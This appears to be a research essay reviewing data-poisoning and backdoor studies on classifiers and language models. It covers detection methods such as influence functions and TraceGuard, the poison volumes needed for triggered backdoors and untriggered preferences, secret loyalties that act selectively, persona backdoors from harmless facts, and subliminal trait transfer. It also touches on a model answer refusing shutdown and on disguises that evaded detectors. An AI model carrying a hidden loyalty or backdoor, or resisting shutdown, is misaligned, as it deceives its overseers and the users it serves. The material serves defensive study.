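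Now take a photograph of a stop sign that carries an attacker's trigger, and suppose the attacker wants the model to read it as a speed limit. Esfandiari and colleagues count the attack as effective on this image, at threshold r, if two conditions hold:

- With the clean data, "speed limit" has a p-value below r and below that of "stop".
- With the poisoned data, "speed limit" has a p-value above r, and no other label does.

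The clean prediction set then excludes "speed limit", while the poisoned set contains only that label, so the two sets are disjoint. This would be unusual if both datasets were clean. Each set would contain the right label with probability at least 1 − r, so if the datasets were independent, both would contain it with probability at least (1 − r)². With r = 0.05, the sets would be disjoint at most 9.75 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful when a poisoned dataset shares most of its examples with the clean one, but without that assumption the limit rises only to 2r, or 10 percent. Esfandiari and colleagues' Conformal Separability Test therefore treats an image with disjoint prediction sets as poisoned.

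The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definition. An attack counts as effective only if the clean and poisoned data lead to confident, incompatible answers about the same image, so comparing the answers reveals the attack. The definition applies to classifiers, and an equivalent for chatbots would miss small shifts that add up over many conversations. If a manipulation raised a company's share of recommendations from 20 to 22 percent, both prediction sets would contain that company along with several competitors. The manipulation would not count as effective on any single question, although it could be worth a lot of money over millions of conversations.

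Esfandiari and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of traffic signs, using 500 clean and 500 triggered images that the models had not seen in training. These are the results with r = 0.05:

| Images | Poison rate | Attack succeeded | Triggered images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
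| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Detection improves as the attacks become more successful, as the theorem would suggest. But an attack can succeed in the ordinary sense without meeting the strict definition. On traffic signs at a poison rate of 0.01 percent, the attack worked on 87.8 percent of triggered images, while the test flagged only 72.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of images, but it seems that the attack worked on about one triggered image in seven without the test flagging it.

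The method also did fairly well against a subtler attack, which slightly alters other training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. The method missed 9 percent of cases and raised false alarms in 3 percent.

### What the defender must already have

To run the comparison, an auditor needs a dataset known to be clean and an input that already carries the trigger. Both are hard to obtain. Ordinary photographs don't activate a backdoor, so the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

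The test looks more useful as a monitor on a deployed model, since the attacker then supplies the trigger. The monitor would have to run before anybody acts on the model's answer, and the company would still need the clean data. The company doesn't need the trigger to detect a manipulation with large expressed breadth, because ordinary inputs bring out the altered behavior. A confident change of answer on many of those inputs would be easy to find. This is probably where the theorem best supports the footprint argument, though the changes must be confident as well as widespread.

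The clean data can greatly affect how much damage poison can do without being filtered out. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied attackers who want a classifier to make mistakes in general, so a successful attack has a broad effect by definition. Before training, the defender discards examples that lie too far from the average of their class. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any poison passing this filter could cause.

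For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, the limit on error was 7 percent, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. That result assumes the defender knows the true average of each class. When the defender had to calculate the averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40 percent, because the poison shifted the averages that the filter used.

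Even a filter that knew the true averages of the clean data could miss a small amount of poison with a broad effect. In a film review classifier, 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent while staying within the range that the filter accepted. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features in the reviews, which give an attacker more room. A different detector might have caught the poison.

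Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data a defender needs. In at least some settings, a defender with none cannot be certain whether data has been poisoned. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that if the attacker can alter the data freely, a detector that accepts any clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one.

### Changes that appear only in pairs

Even with a clean reference, the defender has to compare the right quantities. For example, a clean set of 1,000 product reviews might include 500 that mention a certain brand and 500 that are favorable, with 250 that do both. A manipulated version might have the same totals but 350 reviews that do both. The share of the brand's reviews that are favorable would rise from 50 to 70 percent, but a defender who counted brand mentions and favorable reviews separately would find no change.

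Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, proved that such changes can leave the frequency of every individual feature unchanged, and tested whether image generators learn them. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned versions of each generator. In one test with photographs of faces, they strengthened the association between a slightly open mouth and lipstick. In the generated images, their correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.48 with one type of generator and from 0.02 to 0.20 with another. Neither feature became significantly more or less common.

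The attack left some footprint in the first generator, where a standard measure of image quality differed significantly between the clean and poisoned versions. The second generator showed no significant difference. Mohus and colleagues reasonably doubt that a developer would notice such a difference without clean models for comparison, but the attack's stealth then depends on whether the defender has access to such models. In an example with a different pair of facial features, they describe replacing 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58 percent, a change that a check of single features would have missed.

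The obvious defense is to check pairs of features. Mohus and colleagues consider this infeasible in realistic cases because they say the computation grows exponentially, but for pairs it grows only quadratically. A dataset with 100,000 features has about 5 billion pairs, which computers can handle. False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because at the usual 5 percent rate, about 250 million unmanipulated pairs would be flagged by chance.

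A much stricter threshold solves this problem if the defender has a clean dataset for comparison. With a million examples in each dataset, a change of 0.015 in the correlation between two otherwise unrelated features would almost always stand out, even among 5 billion pairs. Without the clean dataset, the defender sees only that two features tend to occur together, as beards and men do, and cannot tell which associations an attacker planted. Mohus and colleagues suggest flagging the strongest associations and having experts review them, but they acknowledge that natural associations can be stronger than planted ones. The method also needs labels for the features, and an attacker may choose features that nobody has labeled.

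Checking every pair could still miss some relationships, because three features can be related even when every pair of them looks independent. 100,000 features form about 167 trillion triples.

### Concentration and breadth

In these theorems, a manipulation's visibility depends on how concentrated its effect is. The effect is concentrated when a few examples each pull hard on an average, or when the model confidently changes its answer about one image. The formulas do not include the number of behaviors that change. The CIFAR-10 backdoors had an expressed breadth of about zero, yet Tran and colleagues found most of the poison. A planted association can affect everything a generator produces and still pass a check of single features.

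The same is true of the documents that chatbots look up before answering. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the genuine passages all support the correct answer and that the attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong answer. They note that their analysis may not apply to manipulations of style. A change of style could affect every answer without any passage having to outweigh the others on a point of fact.

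Breadth does matter indirectly, because the same poisoned documents have to produce several effects. A manipulator who uses 1 percent of the documents to shift one average by 0.05 adds about 0.25 to the variance. To shift ten unrelated averages equally far with the same number of documents, the manipulator has to make those documents more extreme, and the largest variance rises by about 2.5. If the manipulator can plant ten times as many documents, the increase falls back to roughly 0.25. Broader effects therefore require either more extreme documents or more of them, and a test based on variance is much better at detecting extreme ones. Against a large number of less extreme documents, the defender may do better to track where the documents came from.

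However, ten behaviors need not correspond to ten averages. A model might learn one favorable attitude to a company from the planted documents and apply it to laptops, job applications and everything else. The documents' possible effect then depends on how the model learns from them. Li and colleagues approach this by bounding the combined influence that poisoned examples must have for an attack to succeed.

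## Influence functions: what effective poison must have in common

The influence of a training example on a behavior is how much the behavior would change if the example had counted for slightly more or less in training. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take far too much compute for a language model. An influence function estimates the influence from one trained model.

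### How the estimate works

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training examples. Each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and training ideally ends where all the pulls balance. If one example then gets extra weight, it pulls the weights away from this point until the resistance from the other examples stops them. The standard formula for the resulting change in behavior is

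I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ is the weights, x is the training example and f is a numerical measure of the behavior, such as the probability that the model recommends a certain company. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(x, θ), the gradient of the example's loss, represents the example's pull on each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss, which determines how quickly resistance builds up as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement. The same pull moves the weights 100 times as far in a direction with curvature 0.1 as in one with curvature 10.
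- ∇f(θ), the gradient of the behavior, turns the movement of the weights into a change in behavior.

The formula for I(x) follows from the balance point, where the average gradient is zero. Giving x an extra weight w adds w∇L(x, θ) to that gradient, and changing θ by a small Δθ adds about HΔθ. The two cancel when Δθ = −wH⁻¹∇L(x, θ), and the behavior then changes by ∇f(θ)ᵀΔθ, which equals w × I(x). Removing one of n examples corresponds to w = −1/n.

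An average is the simplest case. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its loss on each document is half the squared distance between that weight and the document's score. Training sets the weight to the mean score, the curvature is 1, and a document's influence on the mean is its distance from the mean. If 100 documents have a mean score of 0 and one of them scores 10, the formula predicts that removing it would move the mean to −0.1, close to the exact answer of −0.101.

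### What the estimate leaves out

The formula fits neural networks less well. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, while developers rarely train a network that far. The loss is also often flat in some directions, so H has no inverse. Researchers usually apply damping, which means adding a small constant to the curvature. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The result describes a small adjustment near the trained weights, which may differ from what retraining would do.

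The formula can also miss what examples do as a group. If two documents teach the same fact, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the fact from the other, but removing both could erase the fact from the model. This matters for data poisoning, where many examples usually work together.

The Hessian's size is a further obstacle, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models of that size using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's curvature with a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two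 million. They left out some types of layer and searched only part of the training text. They also expected the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as when complex new circuits form.

### How concentrated is influence?

In these models, some passages had far more influence than most, and the upper end of the distribution roughly followed a power law. Even so, Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical answer was spread across many passages. They took this as evidence that the models were not simply repeating a few memorized texts.

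The most influential passages also became more abstract as models grew. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included one in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay and another about a man struggling to survive in the desert. A defender looking for the source of a broad attitude therefore can't rely on searching for similar wording. High influence alone also isn't suspicious, since ordinary behavior depends more on some passages than on others too.

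Later studies raised doubts about the estimates themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correlate with a change in its behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

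Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain what the model needed to learn. They removed all the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical construction or stated a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. Then they took the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. With the best method for each construction, removed sentences made up about 30 percent of the top ten for reflexive pronouns and as much as 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars." For facts, they made up at most 35 percent. A keyword search had a perfect score on the reflexive pronouns.

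Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. But if an auditor ranked documents by their influence on a model's praise for a company, many of the top documents might be innocent ones that only mention the company.

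### A bound on shared influence

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on text-summarization models, assumes that poisoned examples must have a disproportionate impact to create a lasting bias. *TraceGuard*, by Li and colleagues, gives a bound that makes a similar assumption precise for examples that work together.

Let J be a score that rises as the model shows the attacker's target behavior more strongly. The attack succeeds if adding the poison raises J by at least κ. Li and colleagues divide this increase among the patterns that poisoned examples share, such as a trigger phrase or a false association between two concepts:

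ΔJ = R + ε × (the sum of I(z) over all patterns z)

Here ε is the poison fraction, and I(z) combines how often pattern z occurs among the poisoned examples with how much those examples contribute on average. The remainder, R, covers interactions and errors in the approximation. If the attack succeeds, the I(z) must add up to at least (κ − |R|)/ε. The largest of them can't be smaller than the average, so with |Z| patterns, at least one satisfies

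I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε|Z|)

Suppose the score must rise by 0.5, R is zero, and 0.1 percent of the corpus is poisoned. If all the poison shares one pattern, that pattern must have an influence of 0.5/0.001 = 500. If there are a hundred patterns, each needs an influence of only 5. The table also includes a smaller effect, such as raising a company's share of recommendations from 20 to 22 percent.

| Poison fraction | Patterns | Influence needed for a rise of 0.5 | Influence needed for a rise of 0.02 |
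|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Spreading the poisoned examples across more patterns doesn't change how much each one must contribute. In a corpus of a million examples, the 1,000 poisoned ones must each add 0.0005 to the score on average, whether they all share one pattern or are split among a hundred patterns. But if they are split, the defender has to find a hundred groups of ten instead of one group of 1,000.

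The bound also depends on R being smaller than κ. If interactions among the examples supplied 0.4 of the required 0.5, each of the hundred patterns would need an influence of only 1. Before training, the defender knows neither R nor the number of patterns, so the bound doesn't provide a threshold for flagging examples.

### From influence to something visible

Even a highly influential pattern may be hard to detect, because influence depends on the model that the developer is about to train, and TraceGuard examines the data before that model exists.

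Li and colleagues connect the two through the gradients. A pattern has a large influence only if its examples push the weights in similar directions, because otherwise their effects cancel. In a single layer, the similarity of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their inputs to that layer multiplied by the similarity of the directions in which they push its output. Examples that teach the same target behavior should push the output in similar directions, so the defender looks for examples whose inputs to the layer are also similar.

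To do this, TraceGuard uses encoders, which are existing public models that turn images and text into lists of numbers. An encoder may represent two examples very differently even though the new model will treat them as similar. Clean examples can also share patterns, such as stock phrases in captions. The bound therefore can't guarantee that poison will stand out in anything the defender calculates.

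TraceGuard calculates six features for each image-text pair. Several measure whether similar images have similar captions. Others measure how common a phrase is and whether deleting it would make the caption fit better with those of similar images. TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and looks for a group of examples that appear in the top 10 percent of several. Before removing the group from the data, it can revise the group, for example by adding other captions with the same unusual phrase.

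There is some evidence that these features track how well an attack works. Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisoned examples, and found that the poison stood out more as the attacks grew stronger. When the attacks were at full strength, the best single feature for each caught 28 to 100 percent of the poison while flagging 5 percent of clean examples. A standard score for how well an image matches its caption caught at most 13 percent.

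The connection to influence is looser. The features' correlations with an estimate of each example's influence reached 0.76 in one attack. In another, none exceeded 0.26, yet removing the examples that TraceGuard chose reduced the attack's success rate from 34 to 1.6 percent.

### How well TraceGuard worked

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9 percent of the poison and 23 percent of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 configurations, measured attack success was at most 1 percent after training on the data TraceGuard kept.

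Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of one attack's poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate went from 93 to 94 percent. In a separate experiment, the same attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time when only the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed, and 1.6 percent of the time when all the poison was removed.

Li and colleagues also disguised the poison in three of the attacks, using full knowledge of the defense. For two of them, as the footprint argument predicts, the disguises either failed to hide most of the poison or made the attack largely ineffective. In one case, TraceGuard found only 1 percent of the poison, but the disguise had cut the attack's success without any defense from 87 to 8 percent. The third attack is a counterexample. One disguise reduced detection from 100 to 13 percent without making the undefended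 attack less successful on average, although the results varied a lot between training runs. After filtering, the disguised attack succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for the original.

Other failures had more to do with the defender's tools. With one public encoder, TraceGuard found all the poison from one attack, and with another it found 1 percent. For a different attack, the same switch raised detection from 0 to almost 100 percent. The influence an attack needs can't depend on the defender's choice of encoder, so the footprint TraceGuard measures is partly a product of the encoder it uses.

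The amount and variety of poison also affected detection. TraceGuard missed all the poison from one attack at four tested poisoning rates below 5 percent, although it had caught everything from the same attack in the main comparison. When Li and colleagues mixed four attacks in one dataset, TraceGuard found at least 90 percent of the poison from three of them and less than 1 percent from the fourth. Because TraceGuard ultimately selects one suspicious group, it could be seriously weak against a broad manipulation that uses a different pattern for each behavior.

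TraceGuard is designed to always remove some examples, even from datasets with no poison. It removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples from unpoisoned datasets with a single source, and 20 percent from one that mixed several sources. Within the mixed dataset, it removed 41 percent of the examples from one source and 6 percent from another. A developer with plenty of data may accept this as a precaution, but can't tell from the removals whether anybody manipulated the dataset.

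### Tracing poison after training

Once a model has misbehaved, the defender can trace a bad output back to the training examples responsible for it. This is easiest when the manipulation has large expressed breadth.

*f-INE* (2025) describes a test of its method on a model trained on planted instructions that made it more negative about Joe Biden. The method ranked more than 60 percent of those instructions in the top 20 percent of the data by influence, compared with 44 percent for an earlier method and an expected 20 percent for a random order. A reviewer would still have to check a fifth of the data and would miss more than a third of the poison.

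In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, Li (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of which falsely associated a certain name with positive sentiment. To find those 1,000, Li estimated every example's influence on 100 test sentences, then reversed the sentiment and estimated it again. Most examples' influence should change sign. Li flagged 653 examples whose influence was strong and kept the same sign.

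Removing these 653 examples, about 1 percent of the data, and fine-tuning again brought the model close to its clean behavior on the tasks the attack had affected. Yet only 23 of them were poisoned, so 977 poisoned examples remained. Li attributes the recovery to most examples having almost no influence. Removing 630 influential clean examples may instead have shifted the model's answers enough to offset the bias. The bias was fairly small, since the poison had raised the share of positive answers across all 32 test tasks from 62.1 to 64.4 percent. A run that removed only the 630 clean examples would help distinguish these explanations.

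A second test, on math problems, gives clearer evidence. The poison taught a model to give a fixed, absurd answer whenever a certain name appeared. Li removed the 100 most suspicious examples, 15 of them poisoned, and the retrained model stopped giving that answer. Li says the method requires no prior knowledge of the attack, but the sentiment test used sentences chosen for their high concentration of the trigger, so a defender would need to have noticed some of the affected inputs.

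Standard attribution methods often miss the responsible examples even when the defender has an affected input. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, EK-FAC, in *Δ-Influence*, using three attacks on each of two sets of small photographs. Depending on the attack, EK-FAC found between 17 and 100 percent of the poisoned images, and at least 96 percent of the images it flagged were clean. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack in three of the six cases.

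Δ-Influence measures how a training example's influence changes when the defender alters the affected image. It pairs the image with a random label, applies ordinary changes such as blurring or rotation, and recalculates the influence of every training example. A poisoned example's influence should fall sharply each time, because the changes break the association it created. The influence of clean examples changes less consistently, so the method flags only examples whose influence drops after nearly every change. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack in all six cases, although most of the flagged images were clean.

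In one of these attacks, Witches' Brew, the attacker altered 500 training images to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Δ-Influence identified only about 97 of them, but retraining without the images it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 403 instead had no effect on the attack's success. The comparison isn't quite even, because the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images. Still, most of the altered images were apparently unnecessary, so the attack's structural breadth was larger than its effect required. To stop another attack, which used a faint pattern across the whole image, the defender had to remove nearly all the poison.

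Attackers can use influence estimates too. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that small edits to 0.2 percent of the training images could shift an image classifier toward a chosen mistake. The probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the share of cases where it was the model's first choice rose from 10 to 37 percent. Each experiment targeted a single test image, so the results are evidence about narrow effects. In language models, the edits had weaker effects and worked best when they amplified behavior the model had already learned. This slightly supports the LessWrong commenter's bet that very little training would bring out behavior a model already knows.

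## How much data a broad change needs

If Premise 1 is true, a broad change to a language model should take more planted data than a narrow one. The most careful measurements so far are of narrow changes, which need very little of it.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that a data-poisoning attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

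At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. If documents in the largest corpus were as long on average as the planted ones, a defender would be looking for 250 among roughly 155 million.

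Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

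Under Li and colleagues' bound, with a single pattern and no interactions, such a small share of the data needs an influence of about 310,000 to raise a score by 0.5. Poison that makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus needs an influence of 500. A pattern with such high influence should stand out to anyone who can calculate it, but the calculation requires a trained model and some idea of which behavior to measure.

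Like the password that removes a model's guardrails, these backdoors have almost no expressed breadth but nearly total latent breadth. If premise 1 is about latent breadth and the structure it refers to is the training data, the 250 documents are a clear counterexample. They are weak evidence about a manipulation that changes answers for everyone, because in that case clean documents may contradict the planted ones.

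### Preferences without a trigger

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes an early attempt to change a model's answers for everyone by planting text during pretraining, the long first round of training before fine-tuning. The text was meant to favor one side of a comparison, such as one of two products. The resulting models favored that side whoever asked, including on questions the planted text did not contain.

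In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how such a preference depends on the amount of poison. For each of three pairs of competing companies, such as Citroën and Renault, they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts that all favored the same company. They planted 40 texts from each set in a model's training data and kept the other 20 for testing. For each test question, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two answers that differed only in which company they favored.

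A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained without planted text favored the attacker's side in 52.5 percent of comparisons, close to a tie. When planted text made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, the figure rose to 63.7 percent. A hundred times as much planted text, or 0.1 percent of the tokens, raised it only to 71.5 percent.

Graf and colleagues report the poison as a share of the training text, but the number of planted tokens seems to predict the shift better. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a small share of a large model's text can contain as many planted tokens as a larger share of a small model's. The table pairs models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens and gives the shifts in percentage points.

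| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

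Two of the three pairs match closely after pretraining, despite a tenfold difference in the planted share. The untriggered preference also took about as much data as a backdoor. The 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model by 11 points are only slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. This counts against premise 1, although an 11-point shift is a much weaker effect than reliable gibberish. The preference was also broad only in that it needed no trigger. It concerned a single comparison, and Graf and colleagues did not test whether a model that favored Citroën over Renault would also favor Citroën in a conversation about job applications.

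Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the preference in the larger models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found a consistent bias in models that had been through such training, so it isn't settled how long these preferences last. It also found that a gibberish backdoor survived with only 0.001 percent of tokens poisoned. A trigger phrase probably helps a backdoor survive, because clean fine-tuning data almost never includes the phrase but may well include questions about products. A broad change could therefore take little poisoned data to plant but still be hard to preserve through fine-tuning.

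The planted text also has to reach the training data. Developers' crawlers and filters would keep about 4 percent of the short texts that an outsider managed to place on other people's web pages, based on Graf and colleagues' estimates. The outsider would have to place more than 6,000 texts to get 250 into the corpus. The footprint on the public web would be about 25 times as large as the one in the data, which helps a defender who watches the web. An insider who can edit the corpus directly would not leave that public footprint.

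Beliefs that the model already holds seem harder to shift. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines false facts in continued pretraining (training an existing model on more text). Models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time with 10 percent poisoned data and 27 to 33 percent of the time with 50 percent. The rate exceeded 55 percent only when at least 90 percent was poisoned. Individual answers tended to stay the same for a long stretch of training and then flip quickly.

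These percentages aren't directly comparable with Graf and colleagues' because they refer to a different stage of training. The starting points also differed. The clean models had almost no preference between Citroën and Renault, and web pages that compare the two directly are probably rare, so the planted text had little to counteract. A false fact, by contrast, has to replace an answer the model already gives, and any clean text about the same fact counteracts it.

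### Does more poison mean easier detection?

An attacker's need for more poisoned data matters to a defender only if the extra data makes the manipulation easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested this in *Pick your Poison*, using image classifiers with small visible triggers. They varied the number of poisoned images, trained poisoned and clean networks, and ran a detector that had a few trusted images but no access to the training data. The detector searches for a pattern that makes the network misclassify images, then checks whether a repaired copy of the network resists the same pattern.

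Detectability here is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, many more than CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of images | Attack succeeded | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
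| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, detectability rose with the amount of poison until the attack worked almost every time, at about 20 images, and then leveled off. This makes sense for a detector that examines the network, because once the network has learned the trigger thoroughly, more poisoned images add little for the detector to find. A defender who inspects the data would still have more poisoned images to find. The extra images also made the backdoor harder to remove, so an attacker who expects the defender to repair the model has a reason to accept a higher risk of detection.

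The amount of poison is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds when the attacks differ. On CIFAR-10, a version of the attack using only correctly labeled images needed 750 of them to succeed 60 percent of the time, and its detectability was 0.81. Five mislabeled images succeeded slightly more often, with a detectability of 0.56. Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments support the weak version of the footprint argument, but only for structural breadth. Every backdoor caused one kind of mistake, so the experiments did not vary how many behaviors an attack changed.

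### The price of a loyalty

The argument that a secret loyalty takes more data than a simple backdoor is strongest for the most dangerous loyalties. A model with such a loyalty would have to judge when acting on it would be too risky. For the loyalty to outlast the model, the model would also have to pass it on to successors it helps train. An attacker who teaches these behaviors by example might have to include reasoning about concealment in the training data, where a defender could search for it.

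In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 training examples, while a selective loyalty took about 60,000. It isn't clear that breadth explains the difference. The loyal model had to learn when not to act as well as when to act, and both models behaved like normal assistants in ordinary conversations. A loyalty that applied everywhere wouldn't require that distinction, so it might take less data, but it would be much easier to notice.

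The LessWrong commenter who disputed premise 1 would expect the amount of data needed to fall for another reason. A model that already has the relevant knowledge needs only enough evidence to select one character from the many it can already imitate. By the same reasoning, loyalty to an invented trade union would take more data, because the attacker would have to supply the union's goals.

A pointer to a known character might not be enough to create the most dangerous loyalties. Imitating a character for a few answers is much easier than pursuing someone's interests over months while weighing the risk of exposure. But that difficulty depends on how capable and consistent the model is, which is partly separate from how many documents the attacker must plant. Planting more documents is unlikely to help if the model can't plan for months on anyone's behalf.

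### Ninety harmless facts

Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested something close to a pointer in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog. Each fact looked harmless on its own, and none of the examples named him. The model put the facts together and took on Hitler's persona, which also affected its answers on subjects the facts didn't cover.

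When Betley and colleagues mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones, the persona appeared only in response to a trigger (recounted in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The poisoned examples made up about 3 percent of a small fine-tuning set. In a separate experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated American bird names. The model began to answer other questions like someone from the nineteenth century.

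These are probably the strongest counterexamples to premise 1 if "structure" means the training data. A persona can change the tone and content of almost any answer, yet 90 short facts were enough to bring it out. Emergent misalignment from insecure code is similar, but a reviewer could see that the code is bad, whereas a list of old bird names would not look like an attempt to change how a model discusses politics.

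Each fact about Hitler was harmless alone, but the set could be detected. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a description of what to look for, and it flagged all of the persona examples and almost no clean ones. They also found every persona example by comparing word frequencies with those in a clean version of the dataset. Detection would be harder for a defender who had neither a clean reference nor a suspicion about Hitler. Their own attack shifted a model's sentiment toward a chosen person, country or religion. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, and no filter they tried reliably stopped it.

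### Traits that travel through numbers

Training data can also change a model's behavior without containing anything a reader could recognize as related to that behavior. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences developed a stronger preference for owls, although the sequences contained nothing about animals. In another, a student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, even though Cloud and colleagues had filtered out anything obviously misaligned.

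The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, and it nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues used models from different families. A toy example helps explain why. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is a, and its answer to a number puzzle is a + b. Raising the teacher's a by 0.1 also raises its puzzle answer by 0.1. If a student starts with the teacher's original weights, training it to match the new answer raises a and b by 0.05 each, because the answer is equally sensitive to both. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's. If the student were a different model, whose puzzle answer depended on b alone, learning the same answer would leave its preference for owls unchanged.

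Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its new trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, with squared error as the loss, moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this follows the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

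Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient descent step on some loss, the student's step reduces the same loss unless the product is zero.

The theorem covers one small step and gives no minimum for how far the student moves. It also assumes plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight. In their own experiment with number sequences, Clarke and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transmit the trait, but a common method that adapts the step size to each weight did. The theorem therefore explains only part of what happens in practice.

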